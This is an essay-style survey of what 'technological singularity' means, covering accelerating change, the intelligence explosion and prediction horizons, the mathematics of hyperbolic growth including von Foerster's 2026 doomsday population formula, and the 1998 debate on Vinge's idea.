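Kurzweil had made a similar choice four years earlier, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). He preferred to see the singularity as a "surge", which needs only exponential growth, rather than a "wall", which he took to imply infinitely fast change. More also preferred the surge, and pointed out that a prediction horizon can move. People living through rapid change may not see many years ahead, but each year they see a little further than they could the year before. On that view, there needn't be any year in which everybody reaches the wall.

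### One future and three verdicts

Suppose that from 2030 to 2070 the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, exactly as a forecaster predicted in 2030. Those twenty doublings increase it about a millionfold. In 2045 AI systems overtake the best human scientists, and they soon do nearly all research, including research on AI. But discoveries become harder to make about as fast as the systems get better at making them, so the doubling time stays at two years. By 2070 most diseases are gone, few people have jobs, and the AI systems spend much of their time on an activity that no human can understand.

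This future satisfies both claims of accelerating change, though it isn't obvious when the singularity took place. Kurzweil accepts that an exponential curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere. When the ARPANET doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, he wrote, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million. On a logarithmic graph the two steps look identical, but the later one changed the world far more. Since no point on the curve marks the singularity, its date depends on when the effects seem large enough to count.

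In the same future, the strong claim of the intelligence explosion is false. Machines design better machines, as Good expected, but progress is never faster than the old trend. The core claim of the event horizon is true, because there has been a difference in kind, and no one in 2030 could have described what the AI systems do all day. But the future wasn't absolutely unpredictable, since the forecaster was right about computing power for a quarter of a century after the AI systems overtook us. Three people in 2070 could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened.

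A small change reverses the first two verdicts. If one AI system finds a way to redesign itself in 2045 and goes from the level of a good scientist to far beyond any scientist in a week, an intelligence explosion has occurred, and the forecaster's curve is useless from that week on.

These differences also affect what counts as evidence now. In the comments on a post in More's newsletter, a reader noted that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% in the next 35 years, the opposite of what you'd expect near a singularity. Another commenter agreed that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential, but replied that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend. The productivity figures are a problem for anyone who thinks the whole economy is accelerating, but almost irrelevant to someone who expects a sudden explosion. Sandberg thought that historical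 data on rates of change could probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. If so, people who expect an explosion can't use charts of past growth as evidence for it.

### How the meanings ran together

Yudkowsky had first complained about people mixing these meanings seven years before he named the three schools. In the December 1999 issue of *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, a writer had defined the singularity by the rushing pace of change, the graphs of processing power, and the resulting failure of prediction. In a letter the magazine published in March 2000, Yudkowsky objected that this wasn't the historical meaning. He thought the word had come full circle, from a mathematical function going to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in our understanding of the future, and back to infinity.

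Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human minds to the centre of a black hole because our models fail in both places. Other people then tried to calculate when our models would fail. The most famous attempt extended Moore's law until it reached the estimated processing power of a human brain. This gave 2035, a date Yudkowsky already considered obsolete. Others looked for the year when engineers would control individual atoms, or when life expectancy would start to rise by more than a year every year.

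Meanwhile, people were asking what would happen after the singularity. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing speed might take half as long as the one before, and computing speed would become infinite within a few years. Yudkowsky and others proposed this, though he said they were only half serious. By then "singularity" meant both a date on a graph and an infinity, so people could mistake any graph that went to infinity for the singularity. Yudkowsky's example was world population, which seemed to fit a curve that became infinite in 2029, though that curve had nothing to do with greater-than-human intelligence.

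Yudkowsky's letter wrongly credits Vinge with the first use of the word, which appeared in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann 25 years before Vinge's magazine piece. Yudkowsky also later declared everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete", which presumably includes the letter. But other writers do combine the meanings in the way he described. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint of the 1993 essay, opens with the acceleration of technological progress and, two sentences later, gives greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the coming change. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) puts Vinge in two of Yudkowsky's schools.

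Yudkowsky himself didn't always keep the meanings apart. His letter ended by defining the singularity as both the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of our predictions. Later, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good's intelligence explosion was what Kurzweil and Vinge had called the singularity. Replying to a reader of Kevin Kelly's newsletter, someone (apparently Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine) admitted to the same conflation.

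New meanings still appear. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, reports that academics understand the term as a hypothetical scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it. If it did, an intelligence explosion could happen without a singularity in Harillo Pla's sense.

### Sandberg's list and Eden's formula

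Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature. He agreed that the major groupings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, and credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. He also listed self-improving technology, which needn't involve greater intelligence, and the emergence of superintelligence by any route. Others used the word for a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity merging into a single super-organism, or for a crisis in a society that has become too complex to be stable. He included infinite progress, but noted that few people, if any, found it plausible.

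The remaining meaning, the inflexion point, assumes that growth follows an S-shaped curve. The singularity is then the moment when growth is fastest and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people expect. Sandberg cited one attempt to fit such a curve to the history of physics, which put the midpoint, and so the singularity of physics, in 1925. Yudkowsky had already dismissed the inflexion point as only a definition, because its supporters hadn't said why the moment would be interesting or what would follow from it.

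Sandberg used the nine meanings as labels for mathematical models, and many models needed two or three labels. He did not try to reduce the meanings to one. After several years of conferences and a book on the subject, Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He distinguished a singularity of machines, often a threat to human existence, from one in which people make themselves superintelligent, which usually sounds appealing. He thought that much of the public argument came from confusing the two.

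Eden's three conditions are useful for ruling out events such as the ARPANET's first packets, which involved no superintelligence. But he defined each one very broadly. The thing that accelerates can be intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through a system, and the discontinuity can last a few hours or several decades. Two accounts can therefore meet all three conditions and describe quite different events. The growth Kurzweil describes is continuous throughout, so it meets the discontinuity condition only if any large enough change counts as one.

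Some of the conditions can also be met without the others. Eden discussed the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones in the history of the universe. Sandberg described a model, based on a sketch of Yudkowsky's, that has superintelligence without acceleration. In it, machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below ours. People hardly notice until it reaches the narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one, and then it seems to shoot past. It would be odd to deny that this was a singularity because the machines had improved at a constant rate.

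A stronger reason to doubt that Eden unified the concept is that his formula leaves out what causes what. Kurzweil thinks acceleration eventually produces superintelligence, while Good thinks superintelligence produces the acceleration. Both accounts include acceleration and superintelligence, but testing them requires different evidence and watching for different signs. Eden's formula just adds the rival meanings together, so people who disagreed before can all accept it without changing their minds.

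Combining the meanings does at least make the claim easier to refute, because each added condition is another way to be wrong. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, David Wood requires the singularity to be an unprecedented discontinuity that is triggered by AI systems comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasts a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. If the change took fifteen years, or if somebody foresaw the outcome, Wood would have to say either that there had been no singularity or that one of his conditions was not essential.

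### Is the word literal, metaphorical or nonsense?

In 2023, a philosopher argued in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that people should drop the concept of a technological singularity. The philosopher used "singularitarianism" to mean the claims that a technological singularity is likely soon and that people should act to make it beneficial or at least harmless. The argument is a trilemma, in which believers have three options and the philosopher objects to each. It starts from the premise that the concept has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense, or no sense at all.

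A literal singularity is a product of the mathematics and probably never occurs in nature. For instance, a simple formula for water going down a drain makes its speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so water at the centre should move infinitely fast. Real water doesn't, so the formula must stop applying there. This is a serious problem for Boris in *Accelerando*, who requires a singularity to have an infinite rate of change.

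Some definitions of the singularity do not require infinite growth. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his earlier article, Chalmers defined it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Chalmers (2010) had already acknowledged that this might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, though he thought it similar enough to deserve the name. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a neglected class of growth rates that are faster than exponential but do not reach infinity in finite time. A model that does reach infinity can still be useful up to a point, as Sandberg observed of theories of gravity.

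The philosopher anticipated that Chalmers might deny meaning a literal singularity, and answered that Chalmers must then mean a metaphorical one. Another premise of the argument is that the available data don't establish a metaphorical singularity. Believers usually point to exponential trends in computing, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the same data fit a future in which progress levels off. The philosopher thought progress was more likely to level off, because growth in nature always meets limits.

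This weakens the strong claim of accelerating change, since a forecaster who can't tell the two curves apart can't safely extend either of them to 2099. It does less damage to Chalmers's definition, because an intelligence explosion can level off and still be an explosion. The height of the ceiling matters more, since an S-shaped curve that levels off at a million times human ability would still bring enormous change. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains were anywhere near the physical limits, which is a reason to expect a high ceiling but not evidence that anyone will get near it soon. The premise therefore weakens the claim that a singularity is likely soon, but it has little effect on the claim about taking precautions, because people can sensibly prepare for something that the data neither establish nor rule out.

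The last premise is that if the concept is nonsense, so are claims that depend on it. That is true, but it applies only to people who can't say what they mean by "singularity". *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, describes the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This definition would still need to specify how rapid, but if AI systems did research for decades and progress stayed slow, that would clearly count against the hypothesis.

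The opening premise is also incomplete, because a technical term can have a metaphorical name and an exact meaning, as "black hole" does. The philosopher also answered this, comparing people who give "singularity" new meanings to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who uses words to mean whatever he chooses. That is a fair complaint about the word, since Sandberg gives nine meanings and Danaylov sixteen. Chalmers could meet it by saying "intelligence explosion" instead, without changing his prediction.

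## Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Boris's "infinite rate of change" may never happen to a real society, but unlike the looser meanings of the singularity, it has an exact date. In some formulas, a quantity becomes infinite at a definite moment, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Anyone who trusts such a formula can work out the year, and even the day of the week.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

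In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size. In symbols, dx/dt = kx, where dx/dt is the rate of change and k is a constant. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow like this. The solution, x = x₀e^(kt), eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite on every date.

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its square, so dx/dt = kx². When x doubles, it grows four times as fast, and its percentage growth rate doubles. The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T depends on the starting size. As the time t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and x goes to infinity.

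An exponential curve contains no date like T. Moving s years along the curve e^(kt) gives e^(k(t+s)), which equals e^(ks) times e^(kt). This is the original curve multiplied by a constant, so changing the units on the vertical axis gives back the same graph. The curve seems to shoot upwards near the right-hand edge of the page wherever the page ends. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls this sameness at every date a symmetry in time, which hyperbolic growth breaks because T is unlike any other date. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so a quantity that has just taken ten years to double will be infinite in another ten.

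Sandberg discusses the general equation dx/dt = kx^p, which produces an infinity in finite time whenever p is greater than 1, so the exponent doesn't have to be 2. If something is growing now at 2% a year, it becomes infinite in 50 years when p is 2, in 500 years when p is 1.1, and in 5,000 years when p is 1.01. When p is exactly 1, the growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. The present growth rate is the same in all four cases, so you can't work out p from that rate alone.

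### Each doubling in half the time

Yudkowsky and others used the same mathematics in a half-serious argument about AI systems doing research. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considered it the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems of equal ability then take over the research, running on the computers they design. After two years, the computers are twice as fast, so the AI systems can do the next two years of thinking in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on.

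An infinite number of doublings takes 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years in total, because each doubling uses half of the time left. After ten doublings, the computers are about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and the next doubling takes 17 hours. The twenty-first takes about a minute.

The four-year total assumes that every doubling needs the same two years of thinking and nothing else. Later doublings might well be harder. If each needs half as much thought again as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and the total is eight years. If each needs twice as much thought as the last, every doubling takes two years and growth no longer becomes infinite on a date.

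Making the chips also takes time. If a factory needs at least a month to turn a design into a working computer, the doublings can't come more than once a month. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time it takes to go round the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that, however large the improvement in each round, growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If it does, even adding the same fixed amount in each round can be enough. A delay at the factory could therefore rule out a date on which growth becomes infinite, but growth could still be very fast, since a computer that doubles in speed every month is about 4,000 times as fast after a year.

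Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a model in 1985 that also becomes infinite. In Sandberg's summary, computing power per dollar doubles faster as the community of human and artificial computer scientists grows, and people spend money to add more artificial ones. Starting from a doubling time of four years, the community becomes infinite in less than five years at one level of spending, and in just over 21 years at a hundredth of that level. The budget therefore affects when the community becomes infinite much more than whether it does. Both results depend on the assumption that nothing else slows the growth.

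### Friday 13 November 2026

The most famous date of this kind came from a formula for world population. In November 1960, the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They had collected 24 estimates of the population at dates from the time of Christ to 1958.

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different, because they can communicate and form coalitions against nature. A larger population might then make life easier for each member, so the growth rate would rise as the population did. They fitted a formula of this kind to their estimates and got

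N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is nearly a pure hyperbola. Its typical error was about 7%.

The exact day was a joke. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which fell on a Friday in 2026. The margin of error on 2026.87 was five and a half years either way, and even without that margin, two decimal places only narrow the date to between 12 and 16 November.

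He and his colleagues were more serious about the trend. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko's analysis gives some reason to doubt this, because he found that growth sped up sharply around 1700 and that the curve that fits the earlier data doesn't become infinite until 3130. The formula also fails if you run it far enough backwards, as the three authors pointed out themselves. It puts the first human being, alone, about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

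Von Foerster and his colleagues thought technology would keep food production in step with population, and that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Time magazine introduced von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race". But as *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out, he and his colleagues didn't mean that the population could become infinite. They wanted people to limit it first, with a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat".

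The table compares their formula with the actual population, in billions. The figures for 1960 and 1987 use the milestones in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). For July 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, while Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives 8.3 billion.

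| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 1 July 2026 | 479 | 8.2 to 8.3 |

The date has now passed, and the world population is still about 8.3 billion. The formula no longer gives a real number, because it requires raising a negative number to the power 0.99. If the exponent is rounded to 1, the formula gives about minus three trillion people for early December 2026.

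### When and why the formula failed

Writers date the formula's failure anywhere from the 1960s to 2000, partly because some look at the growth rate and others at the number of people. According to Johansen and Sornette, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970. The formula implies only 1.7% for that year, so the real population was growing faster than the formula predicted. By about 1980 the formula also required 2.1%, and it has required more than that ever since. It required about 14% for 2020, while the actual rate in 2026 is about 0.8%.

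The formula was fairly accurate for a third of a century, and the population did not fall behind it until the 1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it fell behind in about 1993. The two accounts hardly disagree, because the formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, almost exactly the real figure.

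The forecast failed because people had fewer children. In models that produce a hyperbola for population, extra wealth usually turns into extra people. In one by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, output per person stays at subsistence level. More people invent more technology, which makes it possible to feed more people, and the population goes to infinity. This describes much of history reasonably well, but in the twentieth century people became richer and chose smaller families. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, reports that the average number of births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in the UN's 2024 figures. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is about the cut von Foerster and his colleagues wanted, and it happened without the "peoplo-stat", the control mechanism they proposed.

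A formula that predicts an infinite population must stop applying before the infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows one way this can happen. It derives von Foerster's hyperbola from a more general growth equation by assuming that a certain term is small, but near the infinity that term is large, so the derivation fails. The formula can also fail much earlier. World population stopped following the curve more than thirty years before the predicted date of the infinity, and the formula gave no indication of when this would happen.

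Johansen and Sornette took the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and tried to date it better. They got tolerable fits to the population data with the infinity set at 2030, 2040 or 2050. When they fitted the year as well, they got 2078. A more elaborate formula that added oscillations around the main trend gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. Yakovenko prefers 2030, and expects the population to peak then at 8.23 billion. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its estimate for 2026 is already above Yakovenko's peak, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.

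Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) found in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* that the doomsday formula describes about 290 years of industrial-era population growth very well, but that growth then shifted to a different pattern and avoided becoming infinite. They expect similar constraints to save us from an AI singularity. They are probably right that AI's growth won't become infinite, but population is a poor guide to when it will slow. Parents decided to have fewer children, and nothing obviously equivalent limits the companies that build AI systems.

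People still fit hyperbolas to data to predict when the singularity will happen. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking essay, fits one to each of five measures of AI progress. Only one measure curves towards infinity and so yields a date, which the essay gives to the millisecond.

### Weak and strong singularities

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the economist Ihor Kendiukhov proposed a model in which AI progress is exponential at first and hyperbolic later. He distinguished a weak singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, when it approaches infinity in finite time. While people do the engineering, the level of AI, A, grows exponentially at the rate kIA, where k is a constant and I is the fixed intelligence of the human engineers. When A reaches I, AI systems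 become the engineers, the rate becomes kA², and the growth is hyperbolic.

As an illustration, he used processor performance as the measure of AI, assumed that it doubles every 18 months, and put the human brain at 100 times the level of the best computers. The weak singularity would then come after about 10 years and the strong one about 2 years later, around 2032. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves both dates by about five years, but the estimates he cites range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. By his formula, the highest would put the strong singularity in the early 2060s and the lowest around 2005.

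Under the strong definition, people don't have to agree on how far beyond us a machine must be to count as a singularity, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold. In Kendiukhov's example, AI reaches a thousand times the human level about 19 hours before the infinity, so a threshold of a million times would delay the date by less than a day. But the strong singularity can't literally happen, as Kendiukhov accepts, and the definition is useful only if the model holds until very close to the end. He also shows that if the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, although the weak singularity still happens.

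In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) objected that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. He compared 2^t, which is finite at every t, with 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Walsh called this a quibble, and it does little to weaken the idea that machines will far surpass us. But a proponent who relies on exponential growth has to get the date from something else, such as the year when the curve crosses an estimate of the brain's computing power. Kendiukhov points out that the economist William Nordhaus's tests for a singularity don't distinguish between the two kinds of growth.

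Walsh's second quibble is more troublesome. Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Hyperbolic growth still becomes infinite on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of infinity is infinite, but other changes of scale remove the infinity. If you replace x with x/(1 + x), for example, the result never exceeds 1. Population doesn't have this problem, because everyone counts people the same way.

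### What would explode?

The series of halving intervals leads to infinite computing speed, but Hutter argued that this need not mean infinite intelligence, or even a noticeable increase in intelligence. He imagined a society of minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the speed grows hyperbolically, they experience an endless future within a finite period of outside time. People outside would at first see the society moving too fast to follow. Later it might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

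Speeding up only the minds would give them longer to think about each decision, which should improve their decisions up to a point. That point comes early in noughts and crosses, where extra thinking time can't improve on perfect play. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no computer we know how to build could search far enough to find it.

The real world is much richer than chess, but Hutter thought intelligence might have an upper limit there as well. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and scored it from 0 to 1, so infinite intelligence is impossible by definition. Intelligence may still be able to increase enormously, because Hutter doubted that people are anywhere near the top of the scale. He also thought physics probably forbids a strict singularity, but that turning the whole planet into the most efficient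 computers possible would be a reasonable approximation.

He used chess to show how easily the choice of scale can create an infinity. Suppose perfect play scores 1, and a program's score rises steadily towards it, so that at time t the score is t. If you instead measure the program's intelligence as 1/(1 − t), it becomes infinite at time 1. A forecast of infinite intelligence on that date would be correct, even though the program had only run out of ways to improve.

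## Expecting a change that cannot be described

A formula with a finite-time singularity gives an exact date, but it predicts only that some quantity will become infinite on that day. Vernor Vinge gave only a range of years and named a cause, minds greater than ours, but he held that nobody could describe the result. It isn't obvious what someone expects if they expect a change but can't say what will be different.

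### Vinge's argument

Vinge first met the problem while writing fiction. He wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and he sent a similar one to the editor John Campbell. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a former reference site covering AI safety.

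Vinge turned this into a claim about history in his 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the main passage. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought science-fiction writers already felt the effect, because they had to put a nuclear war between the present and any story set more than a century ahead to keep the world backward enough to be intelligible.

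He made the case at length in his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. By then the difficulty had become "an opaque wall across the future". He never numbered the steps of his argument, but the two texts together give something like this:

1. Technology will produce minds greater than ours.
2. Those minds will shape what happens next.
3. We cannot predict minds greater than ours.
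4. So we cannot predict what happens next.

He described four ways the first premise could come true: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so along with their users, connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. He stated the second premise most clearly in a 2001 interview in the magazine *Locus*, which the dictionary also quotes. He said that once we had a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

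The third premise rests on an analogy with animals. They adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would leave us roughly as far behind as animals are now. Vinge called a human mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and thought many speculations about superintelligence were only about this. Strong superhumanity would also differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

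The conclusion follows only if such minds shape everything that matters and nothing about them is predictable. Both conditions are doubtful. Whatever a superintelligence wants, it presumably can't send a signal faster than light. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggested using the laws of physics in this way to rule out some futures, even if nobody could identify the right one.

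Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would take over everything people care about. He compared our position with that of bacteria, which have as good a claim as we do to be the dominant species. Vinge liked this, and added that superintelligences might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. In that case much of human life could go on about as predictably as before, even though nobody could predict what the superintelligences would do. But he worried that some second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck near us.

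### The 1998 debate

Nielsen was one of thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea at the invitation of the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity wandered so widely that nobody examined any one claim for long. He hoped to fix this by concentrating on Vinge. He invited 34 people, counting himself. After the thirteen had commented and Vinge had replied, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. I. J. Good was invited but was not one of the thirteen.

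Most people Vinge talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind, but if they granted that, they found the rest fairly easy to accept. Hanson's commentators mostly granted it and instead disputed the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Hanson objected most to the word "unknowable". Vinge had told *Wired* in 1995, in a passage kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He had also compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly, not because we are a certain amount more intelligent. Since people can think abstractly and have sciences of the mind, he argued, they should be able to grasp in general terms how a far more capable mind works, even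 if it takes them a long time. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as it always has, rather than end abruptly.

He is probably right about the goldfish, but people can understand things they could not have predicted. A clever Roman merchant could not have foreseen a container port, though a patient teacher could have explained one to him. If people could understand a posthuman invention only after it had been made and explained to them for years, most of Vinge's claim would still hold.

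Another participant, Hal Finney, accepted the comparison that we would be to posthumans as insects are to us, in one of the fifteen posts that survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so it makes little sense to say that they fail to understand humans. Evolution has given them a working model of the world. A butterfly's model includes the rule that large moving animals are best avoided, which is a good rule because some people catch butterflies. Fleas, ants and cockroaches have done even better, and thrive in our houses. Insects' models leave out nearly everything about us, but they get right the few things that matter to an insect. We might likewise predict some simple facts about posthumans that matter to us, without following their thoughts.

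This is a good reply to anyone who says we can know nothing. It is less comforting than it sounds, because the insects in our kitchens are the ones whose models happened to work. The dodo's model didn't include anything like sailors who would hunt it, and the dodo went extinct. Evolution also corrected the cockroach's errors by killing cockroaches over many generations, and we may not get that many attempts.

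In reply to Hanson, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument". He fell back on the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his view and thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being. It would have extraordinarily good intuition because an enormous amount of work would go on outside its awareness, as a smaller amount does outside ours.

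Hanson accepted this almost at once. He wrote on 7 September that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and that nearly everyone would agree our descendants might be hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology. He found the timing radical, because Vinge was proposing that what most people thought possible in a billion years would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson could find no analysis to support this. As far as he could tell, Vinge was claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become vastly faster in the last century with little effect on growth. Finney answered that there might be a threshold of total computing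 power that the world's computers had to reach before they made a difference, and that they were still below it.

Vinge didn't take up the invitation to defend the timing. On 16 September he repeated his two claims and added that they left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up, replying "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when we get superhumans. Yudkowsky, who thought Vinge's idea was correct, had already told Hanson more or less the same thing, that nobody could debate the idea until someone developed it into a model with assumptions that people could challenge.

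Two days after Hanson gave up, Yudkowsky posted an account of the affair in the style of the King James Bible. In it, each man understands the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician finds self-reference, the economist finds another economic revolution, and "they are still debating". This is fair enough as a joke about experts, but they would also disagree in this way about an idea with little content of its own.

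### Unpredictable to whom?

A year earlier, on 1 September 1997, Nick Bostrom had raised a more basic problem on the same email list. He was replying to Dan Clemmensen, who had said that he used "Singularity" as Vinge did, for the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom pointed out that this definition makes the singularity relative to an observer at a particular moment. If he managed to predict anything meaningful about how intelligence would develop in the universe, there would be no singularity for him, even if change sped up immensely and computing power exploded.

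Suppose that by 2030 one person has correctly predicted something important about 2050 and another has not, and both then live through exactly the same events. By Clemmensen's definition, a singularity takes place only for the second person. That is an odd thing to say about an event in world history, and it would be odder still if the second person could undo the singularity by reading the first person's prediction.

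Bostrom's remedy was to use "singularity" for the explosive change itself, whether or not anyone could predict the outcome, and to call the failure of prediction "the horizon". He hoped this would also make people less likely to use the idea as an excuse to stop thinking.

A term can be relative to an observer and still be clear. The horizon at sea, for example, depends on how high the observer stands. Someone who wanted to keep Clemmensen's definition could specify the observers, say the best-informed people alive in 1993, and the questions they must be unable to answer. The singularity would then be the same for everybody, but its date would depend on which questions were chosen. The definition would also have changed from a point "past which prediction becomes meaningless" to a point past which those people answer the chosen questions badly.

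Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, thought the relativity went further. In the 1998 discussion he argued, as Max More later did, that the horizon would recede, but his reason was that people's own intelligence would increase as they approached it. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future", he wrote, and nobody would ever reach it. Some people living without modern technology might already think internet users have passed it.

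Vinge agreed with part of this. He wrote that someone who became greater than human would properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" suggested changes that humans could adapt to, and because it implied that the same person would be there to look back. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. You could describe the child as an enhanced embryo, but it seems wrong to say that the embryo merely saw a little further each month. This answers Lorrey only if the change is large enough to break the continuity between the person before and the person after. The uploads in Stross's café still remember Earth, argue about dates and drink beer, and this continuity may be why they find it so hard to agree that anything singular has happened to them.

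### Predicting a champion

The third premise, that we can't predict minds greater than ours, sounds almost true by definition. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gave a proof of one version by extending the point about Deep Blue to any superintelligence. He argued that anyone who could accurately predict its decisions would be as intelligent as it is, and by definition no person is.

The proof shows only that nobody can predict every decision, so some decisions may still be predictable. A beginner can predict a chess champion's move whenever only one move is legal, and quite often when there is an undefended queen to take. Yampolskiy accepts this. He claims only that nobody can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and allows that statistical forecasts may beat chance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification that prediction is impossible "without machine aid".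 Anyone with a second copy of a chess program can predict the first perfectly, but doing this for a superintelligence would mean building another one.

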